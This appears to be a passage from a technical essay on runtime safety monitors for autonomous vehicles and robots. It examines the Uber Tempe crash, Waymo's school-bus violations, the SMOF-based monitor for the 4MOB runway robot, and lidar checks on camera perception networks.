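A monitor that tracked positions and ignored labels could have reacted earlier, since the woman's sideways movement was measurable while she was still in the left lane. A rule against labels that keep changing would probably have triggered in those seconds too. But the position monitor would also raise more false alarms, for instance whenever a vehicle drifted towards the car's lane and then moved back. Even the simpler stopping rule needs a definition of an obstacle that excludes a drifting plastic bag. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing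 at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. It kept an object's history when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Because the new software also got the label right, the simulation can't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

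The crash supports only part of the claim by Ferreira and colleagues that some wrong decisions can't be checked in the code or the sensor readings. Nobody could have found the wrong labels by reading the code. But before the car went on the road, a reviewer could have found the design decisions to discard the history, delay the brakes and leave out people who cross mid-block. A redundant observation source also wasn't hard to find, since Volvo had already built one into the car.

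### Cars that stop for a school bus and then drive on

A rule about obstacles is much less useful when a car can be dangerous without being about to hit anything. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses.

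The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after news coverage of an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. A month later, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email citing 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

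Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. It explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing that NHTSA published. Waymo's cars try not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo didn't mention any failure to recognise a bus in the filing. It said that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were "fully functional" throughout and that no collisions had occurred.

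This is Waymo's account of its own defect, but the company does sometimes name recognition as a possible cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about cars that entered construction zones on freeways, lists "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one possibility. Waymo made no such statement about school buses, which is mild evidence that its engineers did not find a recognition problem behind the incidents of autumn 2025.

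Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The best documented one happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

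The question suggests that the car's software hadn't determined whether the bus was signalling. The NTSB does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, and it has not determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

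Most recently, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update was complete and that it still has to find out what caused them. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

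None of these documents attributes the incidents to a perception error, so they can't serve as examples of a classifier's mistake. Regulators haven't ruled out such an error, though, and NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The incidents are still useful for working out what a monitor would need to observe.

### What the school bus rule refers to

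The law has already done the work of stating the property. Texas, for example, requires drivers to stop, and to stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Leaving aside the time a car needs to come to a halt, an engineer could write the rule in signal temporal logic as

G (activeBus(*t*) → *v*(*t*) = 0)

The arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that whenever a school bus ahead has its signals on, the car's speed *v* is zero.

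A monitor can get the speed from the wheels, but the other quantity is much harder to get. Lidar can detect a large stationary object and measure its distance, but that isn't enough to establish that the object is a school bus and not a delivery truck, or that its red lights are flashing. A single image may not be enough either, because a flashing light can be off when the image is taken. The stopping rule doesn't help, since on 12 January the bus was in the oncoming lanes and the car could pass without hitting it.

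How much this matters depends on which part of the system failed. Suppose Waymo's account of autumn 2025 is correct and the software still registered the bus as signalling when the car moved off. Then the mistake was in the planning. Because the classifier was right, a monitor could have read activeBus from the car's own perception system, without a second source, and raised an alarm as soon as the car started to move.

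That monitor would probably have failed on 12 January. The car's software was uncertain about the signals, and after the agent's answer it presumably treated the bus as inactive. A monitor using the same answer would have reported that the rule was satisfied. The human agent was a redundant source of observation, and the agent was wrong. Other traffic would have been misleading too, since four vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied.

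Waymo could have made the monitor stricter, so that a car stays stopped whenever it can't determine whether a bus is signalling. That would have prevented the violation on 12 January if the monitor had also overridden the agent's answer. But the agent's job is to get cars moving again after needless stops, and a car that overrode every "No" would remain stuck behind buses that had merely parked.

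The bus would be a better second source, because if it transmitted the position of its stop arm by radio, a car could check the rule without recognising anything in an image. The bus in the January incident already had cameras that film vehicles passing while its stop arms are out, but the recordings only help to identify violations afterwards.

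## A mobile robot whose safety rules can be checked

The law gave a clear rule for school buses, but a car could not reliably detect whether a bus was signalling. A robot on a closed runway is an easier case. The French company Sterela developed a prototype called 4MOB to measure the brightness of the lamps along airport runways, a job that people do by hand between about 1 and 4 a.m. The robot carries a light sensor on an arm at its side and drives along the row of lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second, with the sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above them. An operator supervises it on a tablet from the end of the runway, too far away to see it in the dark.

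Researchers at LAAS-CNRS specified a monitor for this robot using the Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF), a method that Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and colleagues presented in *SMOF* (2018). Masson's doctoral thesis, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), gives the fullest account of the 4MOB work. The doubts about whether rule-based monitors can check image classifiers come from this same laboratory, whose researchers have built such monitors and know what they require.

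### From 1,623 deviations to four rules

SMOF starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers draw the robot's mission as a sequence of steps and combine each step with guide words such as "no" and "other than". For example, combining "load the map" with "other than" gives the case where the operator loads the wrong map and the robot may then drive through a prohibited area. For 4MOB, this produced 1,623 possible deviations. Masson rated 97 of them as having some severity and extracted ten hazards.

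Five of the ten hazards are covered by operating rules for people. For example, the control tower has to confirm that no aircraft will use the runway. One hazard, debris left on the runway, was assigned to the robot's mechanical design, and the other four were assigned to the monitor. For each of these four, Masson wrote an invariant, a condition that must always hold, using only quantities the monitor can observe.

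| Hazard | Invariant | Observations | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous speed | Speed stays below a maximum | Speed | Brake |
| Nobody can clear the runway | The robot does not move while communication is down | Time since communication was lost, speed | Full stop |
| Entering a prohibited zone | Distance to the zone stays above a limit | Distance to the zone, speed | Full stop |
| Collision | The moving robot never touches an obstacle | Laser readings, speed | Full stop, or a limit on turning right |

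The communication rule addresses its hazard only indirectly. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must get off the runway. Sterela first considered having it drive itself away, but that would have required certifying the whole chain from navigation to motors, and the robot can't measure its remaining battery charge precisely. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator then has to know where it is, so the robot must not move while its communication link is down. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies*, a web page about the project, gives a looser version, in which the robot must not travel "a long distance" without communication. Masson notes that no method exists for this kind of reformulation and that it depends on the engineer's expertise.

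The rule about prohibited zones depends on a second source of information. The monitor uses the robot's position and the stored positions of the zones to calculate the distance between them. If the operator loads the wrong map, and both the monitor and the planner (the software that chooses the robot's path) use it, they will make the same mistake. The hazard analysis therefore recommended marking the zones themselves, so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map.

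### Warning states and the model checker

SMOF puts a margin in front of each safety limit, because a monitor that reacts only when an invariant breaks acts too late. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a robot that will inevitably cause harm above 3 metres per second. Its monitor applies the emergency brake above 2 metres per second. Between the two speeds, the robot is in a warning state, from which it could reach a catastrophic state in one step, so the monitor has to intervene.

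Their main case is an industrial robot from the German company Kuka, an arm on a mobile base that carries boxes among factory workers. According to *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, a 2016 slide presentation by Masson, Machin and colleagues, the robot's hazard analysis contained 100 lines with some severity and led to 13 invariants, of which the monitor could handle seven.

One of the seven concerns the arm. The robot avoids collisions with a sensor that measures distance from the base, so an arm that sticks out beyond the base could hit someone. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base while the base moves at a speed of V₀ or more. With a margin on the speed, there are six states:

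| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | safe | safe |
| Within the margin | warning: lock the arm | warning: brake |
| V₀ or more | warning: lock the arm | catastrophic |

A robot with a folded arm and a speed just under V₀ is already in a warning state, because it could speed up and extend the arm at the same moment.

A model checker, a program called NuSMV, then examines every sequence of states that the model allows. It checks two properties:

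AG ¬cata

AG EF *s*, for every state *s* that is not catastrophic

A means "on every path", E means "on some path", G means "at all times", and F means "eventually". The first property requires that the robot never enter the catastrophic state. The second, which SMOF calls permissiveness, requires that the robot can always get back to every other state. Without it, the model checker would accept a monitor that never releases the brakes.

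Braking alone satisfies the first property but not the second, because the robot could never drive faster than V₀, even with its arm folded. The lock on the arm solves this. Machin and colleagues make no assumption about how the main controller behaves. Their model includes everything the robot could physically do, so the result would hold even if a neural network were steering.

The model checker can also show how a rule limits what the robot can do. On the runway, the only intervention near a prohibited zone is a full stop, and a robot that has stopped there can't drive away. SMOF found no acceptable strategy until Masson relaxed the second property, so that the robot only had to be able to reach each state from its starting state. In practice, this means someone has to go and move the robot after it stops. Masson then merged the rules for all four invariants and checked that none of them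 conflicted, for example by requiring the robot to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### The stopping distance in numbers

The collision rule is easy to work through with invented figures. Suppose that a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, that its monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, and that the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the robot needs this distance to stop:

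*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.30 + 1.125 = 1.425 metres

The monitor compares the distance the laser measures to the nearest obstacle with 1.425 metres plus a margin for measurement error. If the margin is 0.2 metres, the monitor stops the robot when the measured distance falls to 1.625 metres.

The result is correct only if the figures that go into it are. If the robot is on a slope and its brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, it needs 2.55 metres to stop, and the margin is far too small to cover the difference. Engineers therefore have to use worst-case figures. They also have to allow for people walking towards the robot. Sterela assumed a walking speed of up to 5 kilometres per hour, and an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway. A person walking at that speed covers about 2.4 metres in the 1.7 seconds the robot in the example takes to stop, so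 the monitor would have to react when the person is about 3.8 metres away, before any margin is added.

Factories use the same principle under the name "speed and separation monitoring". The simplest version is a light curtain around the robot's workspace that stops the robot when anyone crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that the safety distance can be smaller if the calculation uses the robot's actual braking time and a limit on human speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot in the example would need only about 1.2 metres, including the distance the person walks while it stops. Masson's models compare each variable with a fixed threshold, so a SMOF monitor would always have to use the distance for the top speed, which is safe but stops a slow robot earlier than necessary.

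The speed can come from a wheel sensor and the distance from a laser. Neither depends on the planner, so the monitor still receives the correct values if the planner wrongly treats the path as clear. Machin and colleagues require the monitor's sensors, computation and means of intervention to be independent in this way. The formula also expresses the hazard directly, since a moving robot at zero distance from an obstacle has hit it. This is true of any obstacle, so nobody has to define "human".

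This reasoning assumes that the sensors are right, and Machin and colleagues state that they treat the monitor's sensors as perfect. Masson's thesis opens with a 2016 accident in which a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen over, because it failed to detect the child on the ground. A laser that scans a horizontal plane above a fallen child would correctly measure the free distance at its own height, so the stopping rule would be satisfied right up to the collision.

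### Telling a lamp from a person

The stopping rule alone would have made 4MOB useless, because the robot has to bring its light sensor within 20 centimetres of every lamp. It needs to stop for people but not for lamps. The two lasers in the original design, near the bottom of the robot, detect both but can't tell them apart. With only those lasers, the monitor would have had to keep the robot away from everything, including the lamps.

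The solution was a third laser scanner, higher up on the arm. If a lower laser detects an object and the upper one doesn't, the object is low enough to pass under the arm. The monitor can then apply a different rule to each kind of obstacle. It stops the robot when a high obstacle comes close. If the only obstacle is a low one near the arm, the monitor lets the robot continue but prevents it from steering further right, towards the lamps.

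This was the largest model the team had tried, with 94 warning states, and SMOF couldn't find a strategy for it. Masson wrote one by hand, based on a simpler model with 16 warning states, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive.

So a rule-based monitor can sometimes tell two kinds of object apart without machine learning. Height was enough here because the runway was closed and the low objects that mattered were lamps. In the model, low obstacles never move. Someone lying on the ground beside the robot, low enough to fit under the arm, would count as a lamp.

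### An emergency brake for pedestrians and vehicles

Engineers can't rely on a closed site when a system operates on a public road. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes an emergency brake that must stop for pedestrians but only slow down for vehicles. The first steps of the SMOF method still work for this brake. A hazard analysis would identify a collision with a pedestrian, and engineers can easily state the objective in plain language.

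The later steps would also work if the monitor had a variable with the values "pedestrian" and "vehicle". The rule would be to stop if a pedestrian is too close and to slow down if a vehicle is. This rule has the same form as the one for high and low obstacles on the runway, and a model checker could verify it the same way.

The process fails at the step in between, where engineers have to write the invariant in terms of quantities the monitor can observe. A simple laser can measure the distance to an object but cannot detect whether it is a pedestrian.

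Without that information, the safe choice is to treat every object as a pedestrian. At 15 metres per second, the car in the earlier stopping rule travels 3 metres during its reaction time of 0.2 seconds and another 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 21.75 metres to stop. In SMOF's terms, the rule is safe but not permissive, because the monitor will force an emergency stop if the car is following 20 metres behind another at the same speed, even though the gap isn't shrinking.

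Repeated laser measurements also show how fast the gap is closing, so a better rule could leave the car in front alone without identifying it. This makes the survey's example weaker than it first appears. But pedestrians and vehicles also differ in what they may do next. A van in slow traffic and a person walking along the edge of the lane can have the same measured position and speed, but the van will probably stay in its lane, while the person may step sideways at any moment.

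A size rule, like the runway robot's height rule, would help in some cases. Three-dimensional lidar provides more detail for such rules, and engineers use it to check camera networks. But roads contain far more kinds of objects than a closed runway. In Tempe, Uber's software had lidar data on the woman and still kept changing her label.

The camera image contains the missing information, but Ferreira and colleagues consider a rule about raw pixels infeasible, because a pixel's colour value alone doesn't indicate an impending collision. SMOF's margins would also fail, because they rely on quantities that change gradually. Speed, for example, has to pass through the warning range before it reaches the limit, whereas a pixel can change from black to white between two images without passing through any value that could serve as a warning.

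The remaining option is to use the label from the car's own neural network. That label is not an independent observation, so SMOF's assumption of perfect sensors would extend to the network that the monitor was supposed to check. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional monitors often rely on the perception system's output without checking it.

In a 2021 paper, Ferreira and colleagues named two obstacles to checking image classifiers at runtime: the lack of a redundant source of information and the difficulty of expressing a safety property. In the braking example these are largely the same obstacle, because an engineer with an independent and reliable pedestrian sensor could write the property in one line.

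Better proof tools don't supply that sensor. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote monitoring rules for robots that work alongside people as programs in the proof checker Lean, so the proofs are about the same code that runs. The measurements still come from outside the program, through an interface that each application has to implement. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified safety function that oversees an unverified controller on a nuclear inspection robot. Its safety argument still needs definitions of safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. With methods like these, an engineer could prove that a car always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true, but not that the variable is true whenever there is a pedestrian.

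The survey concludes that engineers should monitor the learned component itself and write the requirements in terms of its inputs, internal values or outputs. This changes what the monitor checks. The runway robot's rule is about hitting things, while a rule about a network's output is about whether to trust a label. (If the monitor rejects the label, the vehicle also needs something safe to do next, which is simpler for a robot that can stand still than for an aircraft that is about to land.)

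The hazard analysis can still show which wrong labels matter. Ferreira and colleagues recommend Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, a technique by Salay and colleagues that rates classification errors by their consequences. For the emergency brake, labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle is the dangerous error, because the car brakes too little. The opposite error causes a needless stop. The danger also depends on distance: at 15 metres per second, a wrong label at 60 metres leaves the car more than two seconds to correct it before it has to brake, while one at 22 metres leaves almost no time.

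## Checking a camera network with LiDAR

The rule for the pedestrian brake failed because no simple sensor can confirm the label "pedestrian". It is easier to check whether the road is empty. If a camera network reports an empty road and a lidar measures something standing on it, one of them is wrong, and a monitor can detect the conflict without identifying the object.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) develops such a monitor for automated cars, with proofs and simulated tests. It extends a design that *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) describes in more detail. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois, who pioneered the underlying idea for control systems in the 1990s, is an author of both papers.

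### A capable component and a simple one

Sha's Simplex architecture combines a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify with a simpler one that engineers can prove keeps the system safe. The complicated controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

Perception Simplex applies this arrangement to objects that a network misses. Its "mission layer" is a complete driving system with neural networks. Its "safety layer" runs a lidar algorithm without machine learning, and brakes only if the algorithm finds an obstacle that the mission layer has not detected and that the car might hit before it can stop. Otherwise the mission layer keeps control, subject to a speed limit.

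Once the network detects an obstacle, this rule leaves the car's response to the network. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the mission layer misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting it may be the least bad option, and the safety layer can't check whether it is.

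The safety layer doesn't need labels, because it needs only the total area that the obstacles occupy. If the obstacles occupy areas *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, a car at position *x* avoids all of them when *x* lies outside their union, *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … The safety layer therefore doesn't need to separate one object from the next.

### How geometry separates an obstacle from the road

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, often 32 or 64. At each step of the rotation, the lasers measure a column of distances. The lowest beam normally hits the road near the car, and the beams above it hit the road further away.

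The algorithm, called Depth Clustering, assumes that the lowest point in each column is road and works upwards. For each pair of neighbouring points it computes the slope of the line between them:

α = arctan(Δ*z* / Δ*x*)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes at a point by more than 10 degrees, the threshold used in the tests, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it in the column as an obstacle.

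This provably works when two neighbouring beams hit something upright, such as the back of a car. The slope from the last road point to the lower hit is some angle α, and the slope between the two hits is 90 degrees. So the slope first changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

When only one beam hits a low obstacle, whether the algorithm detects the obstacle depends on the height of the hit. If the last road point is 1 metre in front of the obstacle, a hit 30 centimetres above the road gives a slope of about 17 degrees, so the algorithm detects the obstacle. A hit at 10 centimetres gives a slope of about 6 degrees, so the algorithm treats the point as road.

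The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be detectable further away. Bansal and colleagues summarise this in a bound. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle if

height ≥ *k* · distance + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the threshold. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum height they calculated stays below half a metre out to 75 metres. They extend the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and measurement noise. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from road, though. Depth Clustering also groups points into objects and filters out noise, and nobody has proved that these steps never discard a real obstacle.

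### From a detection distance to a speed limit

Detecting an obstacle helps only if the car can still stop. If the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, the computer needs a time *L* to react, and the car has a distance *D* in which to stop, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For a simulated car with *a* = 7.5 metres per second squared and *L* = 0.01 seconds, approaching the 75-centimetre-high back of a saloon car, the speed limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The gaps between the lidar's 32 beams restrict the speed far more than its range does.

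The reaction time looks optimistic, because in the measurements the slowest obstacle detection took 0.038 seconds and the slowest run of the fault-handling software took another 0.01. Using their sum, 0.048 seconds, in the formula lowers the speed limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

The guarantee holds only if the obstacle stands still or moves away from the car and is at least as tall as the height assumed in the calculation. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which for the Waymo lidar means 17 centimetres at 75 metres. The lowest beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, and every beam that hits something solid must return enough light for the sensor to record it.

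Weather can violate the last condition. The 2022 paper gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would then reach 10 metres in haze, for which the formula gives a safe speed of about 12 metres per second. In dense fog it would reach 1 metre, but its lowest beam hits the road 3.9 metres away, so the algorithm would have no road point to start from.

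### Tests with missed obstacles

Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random, with 98,224 labelled objects. After they removed objects too close for the main lidar and objects that the car could not hit, 7,565 remained. The algorithm adequately detected 7,402 of these, according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected those too. In 153 cases the labelled box was larger than the object or out of position, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

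No misses in 7,565 objects is a good result, but it can't establish a very low miss rate. Even if every object were an independent test, a true miss rate of 1 in 2,500 would produce no misses about 5% of the time. The objects come from successive frames of the same few scenes, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than 7,565 separate tests would provide.

In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stopped vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. In one set of runs, the vehicle was deleted from the mission layer's detections. Below 17.71 metres per second, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start. Above that speed, they had more collisions. False alarms from the lidar algorithm also caused some needless braking, although they had little effect on the car's speed in a separate run with nothing in its lane.

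The 2026 experiments used TransFuser++, a driving network that takes both camera images and lidar data, in the CARLA simulator. The researchers imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when the network drove alone. Neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex had a collision.

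The researchers created the misses themselves, so the experiments test the response to a miss and don't estimate how often the network misses something. They also took place in daylight and clear weather, without other traffic.

### Which obstacles matter

Perception Simplex can stop a car for an obstacle that isn't in its way. In a further experiment, the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. The car finished the route in all ten runs with the network alone, but in only one with Perception Simplex, because it kept braking to a halt.

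Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by giving the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle the network missed in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles further to the side. With this change, the car finished seven of the ten routes, again without a collision.

Safety standards normally prohibit a verified layer from using unverified output, because that output could mislead it. Bansal and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection are separate functions that don't use each other's results. If only obstacle detection fails, the detected lanes are still correct and the guarantee holds. If lane detection fails, the car is in danger anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic.

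But if both functions fail, the car is worse off with the new design. Let *f*₁ be the chance that wrong lanes make the car's plan unsafe, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that wrong lanes mislead the safety layer. When both functions fail, the chances of an unsafe plan are as follows.

| Design | Chance of an unsafe plan | With *f*₁ = *f*₂ = *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
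| Network alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.75 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.625 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.5 |

The formulas are from the paper, and the value 0.5 is invented. The authors accept the extra risk because double failures lie outside the guarantee of both designs. How much this risk matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In TransFuser++, one network produces both outputs from the same images, so whatever corrupts one may well corrupt the other. The authors' definition of "independent" rules out a path from one function to the other, but not a common cause.

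The paper prohibits the safety layer from using anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detection, since a fault there could cause both layers to fail. By that reasoning, the lidar is also a problem, because TransFuser++ and the safety layer both depend on it. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that no sensor fails.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer can also pass the position of a missed obstacle back to the planner and request a new path. If the new path fails its check, the safety layer brakes. TransFuser++ can't accept such requests, so the researchers tested this feature with a different planner, in a simulator called nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

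A monitor doesn't need lane estimates if it checks only the area the car is about to drive through. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which uses a separate low-mounted lidar and can brake the car independently. It takes the planned path from the main system and calculates the strip of road the car's body will cover, including the extra width its corners sweep in a turn.

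In simulations at up to 30 kilometres per hour, they put a small cylinder at the outer edge of this strip. Their monitor always detected it and stopped the car before a collision. A simpler monitor that followed only the two rear corners missed the cylinder in 58% of runs. Another, which checked a parallelogram in front of the car, always detected the cylinder but often too late, and the car crashed in 36% of runs. All three used the same lidar model, so the differences come entirely from which area each one checked.

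### Four other ways to compare sources

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, measured false alarms more thoroughly. Their monitor also separates obstacles from road by height and slope. It then uses two neural networks to classify unclear cases, but these can only add points to the set of obstacles, not remove any that the height rules have clearly identified.

The researchers used the monitor to check PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on recordings from Lyft. They counted only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The network reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so the results depend on that threshold.

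| Set-up | Missed objects | Detected objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 2,956 | 9 |
| Network alone, threshold 0.1 | 18 | 3,028 | 224 |
| Height rules alone, sensitive setting | 4 | 3,042 | 539 |
| Height rules alone, default setting | 15 | 3,031 | 41 |
| Full monitor alone | 4 | 3,042 | 59 |
| Network at threshold 0.5 with full monitor | 4 | 3,042 | 62 |

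Adding the monitor reduced the misses from 90 to 4, and in all four cases another car hid most of the missed vehicle. False alarms rose from 9 to 62. They came from overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road. The lidar measured all of these correctly, but a monitor without labels has difficulty identifying spray as something a car can drive through. The network and the monitor used the same lidar, so the test can't show how well the monitor would work if the sensor were at fault.

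In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues make the main driving system, rather than the small monitor that checks it, find the evidence for its view of the scene. The driving system has to submit a "certificate", a set of lidar points that supports that view, for the monitor to check. The sensor signs each point so that the driving system can't invent any.

The monitor performs five checks. It tests whether the points assigned to one object are close together, whether they move at similar speeds, and whether points labelled as ground are at ground level. It also checks that every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point, so the driving system can't leave out an area. Finally, it checks whether any object is within the car's stopping distance. *Certified Control* (2021), a longer paper on the same approach, says the monitor can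 be small because checking evidence is easier than finding it. The paper also formally verifies the lidar certificate.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the method in four simulated scenes, one of them based on the Tempe crash. In that scene, the monitor found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have braked. They give no error rates. Their checks don't allow for sensor noise, and a surface at a steep angle to the beam can fail the test for closeness even though it belongs to one object. In the grid check, beams into the sky return nothing, so the certificate records them as points at infinite distance. A surface that absorbs the laser light also returns nothing, so it might pass as open space.

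*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a function monitor that compares a list of objects from a camera with one from a lidar camera. Within a zone around the vehicle, the lists must agree on each object's class, size and distance. The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. The monitor raised an alarm when only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy inside the zone, but not when the dummy stood outside the zone or when both sensors detected a traffic light.

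If both lists are empty, this monitor reports that they are consistent, so it accepts any object that both sources miss. The two sources are also less separate than they appear. Both lists come from the same type of neural network, and both take their distances from the lidar camera. (Checking a network with another network raises problems of its own, which the next section takes up.)

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, later tested a full-size Volkswagen by putting a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled the box a truck, the lidar network gave it no vehicle label, and the Volkswagen made an emergency stop. Their design relies on a majority vote among several networks, but two networks that disagree have no majority, so the monitor could detect the conflict but not determine which network was right.

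A sensor outside the car would view the scene from a different position. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that cars and roadside sensors send each other the objects they detect. A monitor would combine these detections into a shared model of the scene and check for objects that one car had missed. This could reveal a child behind a parked van, whom no sensor on the approaching car can detect. But the messages arrive late and at different times. If an object is moving at 15 metres per second, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 3 metres. The proposal is a concept without experimental results.

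### When both sensors miss

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often it fails at the same moment as the first. Let *A* be 1 if the camera network misses an object and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the same for the lidar algorithm. The camera network misses with probability *p* and the lidar algorithm with probability *q*. The product *AB* is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability of a joint miss. The correlation *r* between *A* and *B* is by definition

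*r* = (P(both miss) − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose each source misses one object in a thousand. If their errors are independent, *r* is zero and both sources miss the same object once in a million. If *r* is 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation, the second term is about 0.0001 and both sources miss the same object about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

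Rare shared failures can produce such a correlation. If one object in ten thousand appears in conditions where both sources always fail, all their other errors are independent, and each source misses one object in a thousand overall, *r* is about 0.1. Improving the lidar algorithm until it made no other errors would cut its miss rate by nine tenths, but the two sources would still both miss one object in ten thousand.

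A common-cause error is one that the camera network and the lidar both make because the same condition misleads them. Darkness affects only the camera, because a lidar supplies its own light, so a lidar could probably have detected the cars that AlexNet missed in dark pictures. Fog, heavy rain and spray affect both sensors, because they scatter the laser beam as well as the light that reaches the camera. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car's roof. A dark, matt surface may return too little light for either sensor, and both may miss a glass door because light passes through it.

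Using a neural network to interpret the lidar data doesn't remove these causes. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring such networks, lists sparse returns, bad weather and partly hidden objects among the conditions in which the networks miss people, and points out that the planner gets no indication that they have missed someone.

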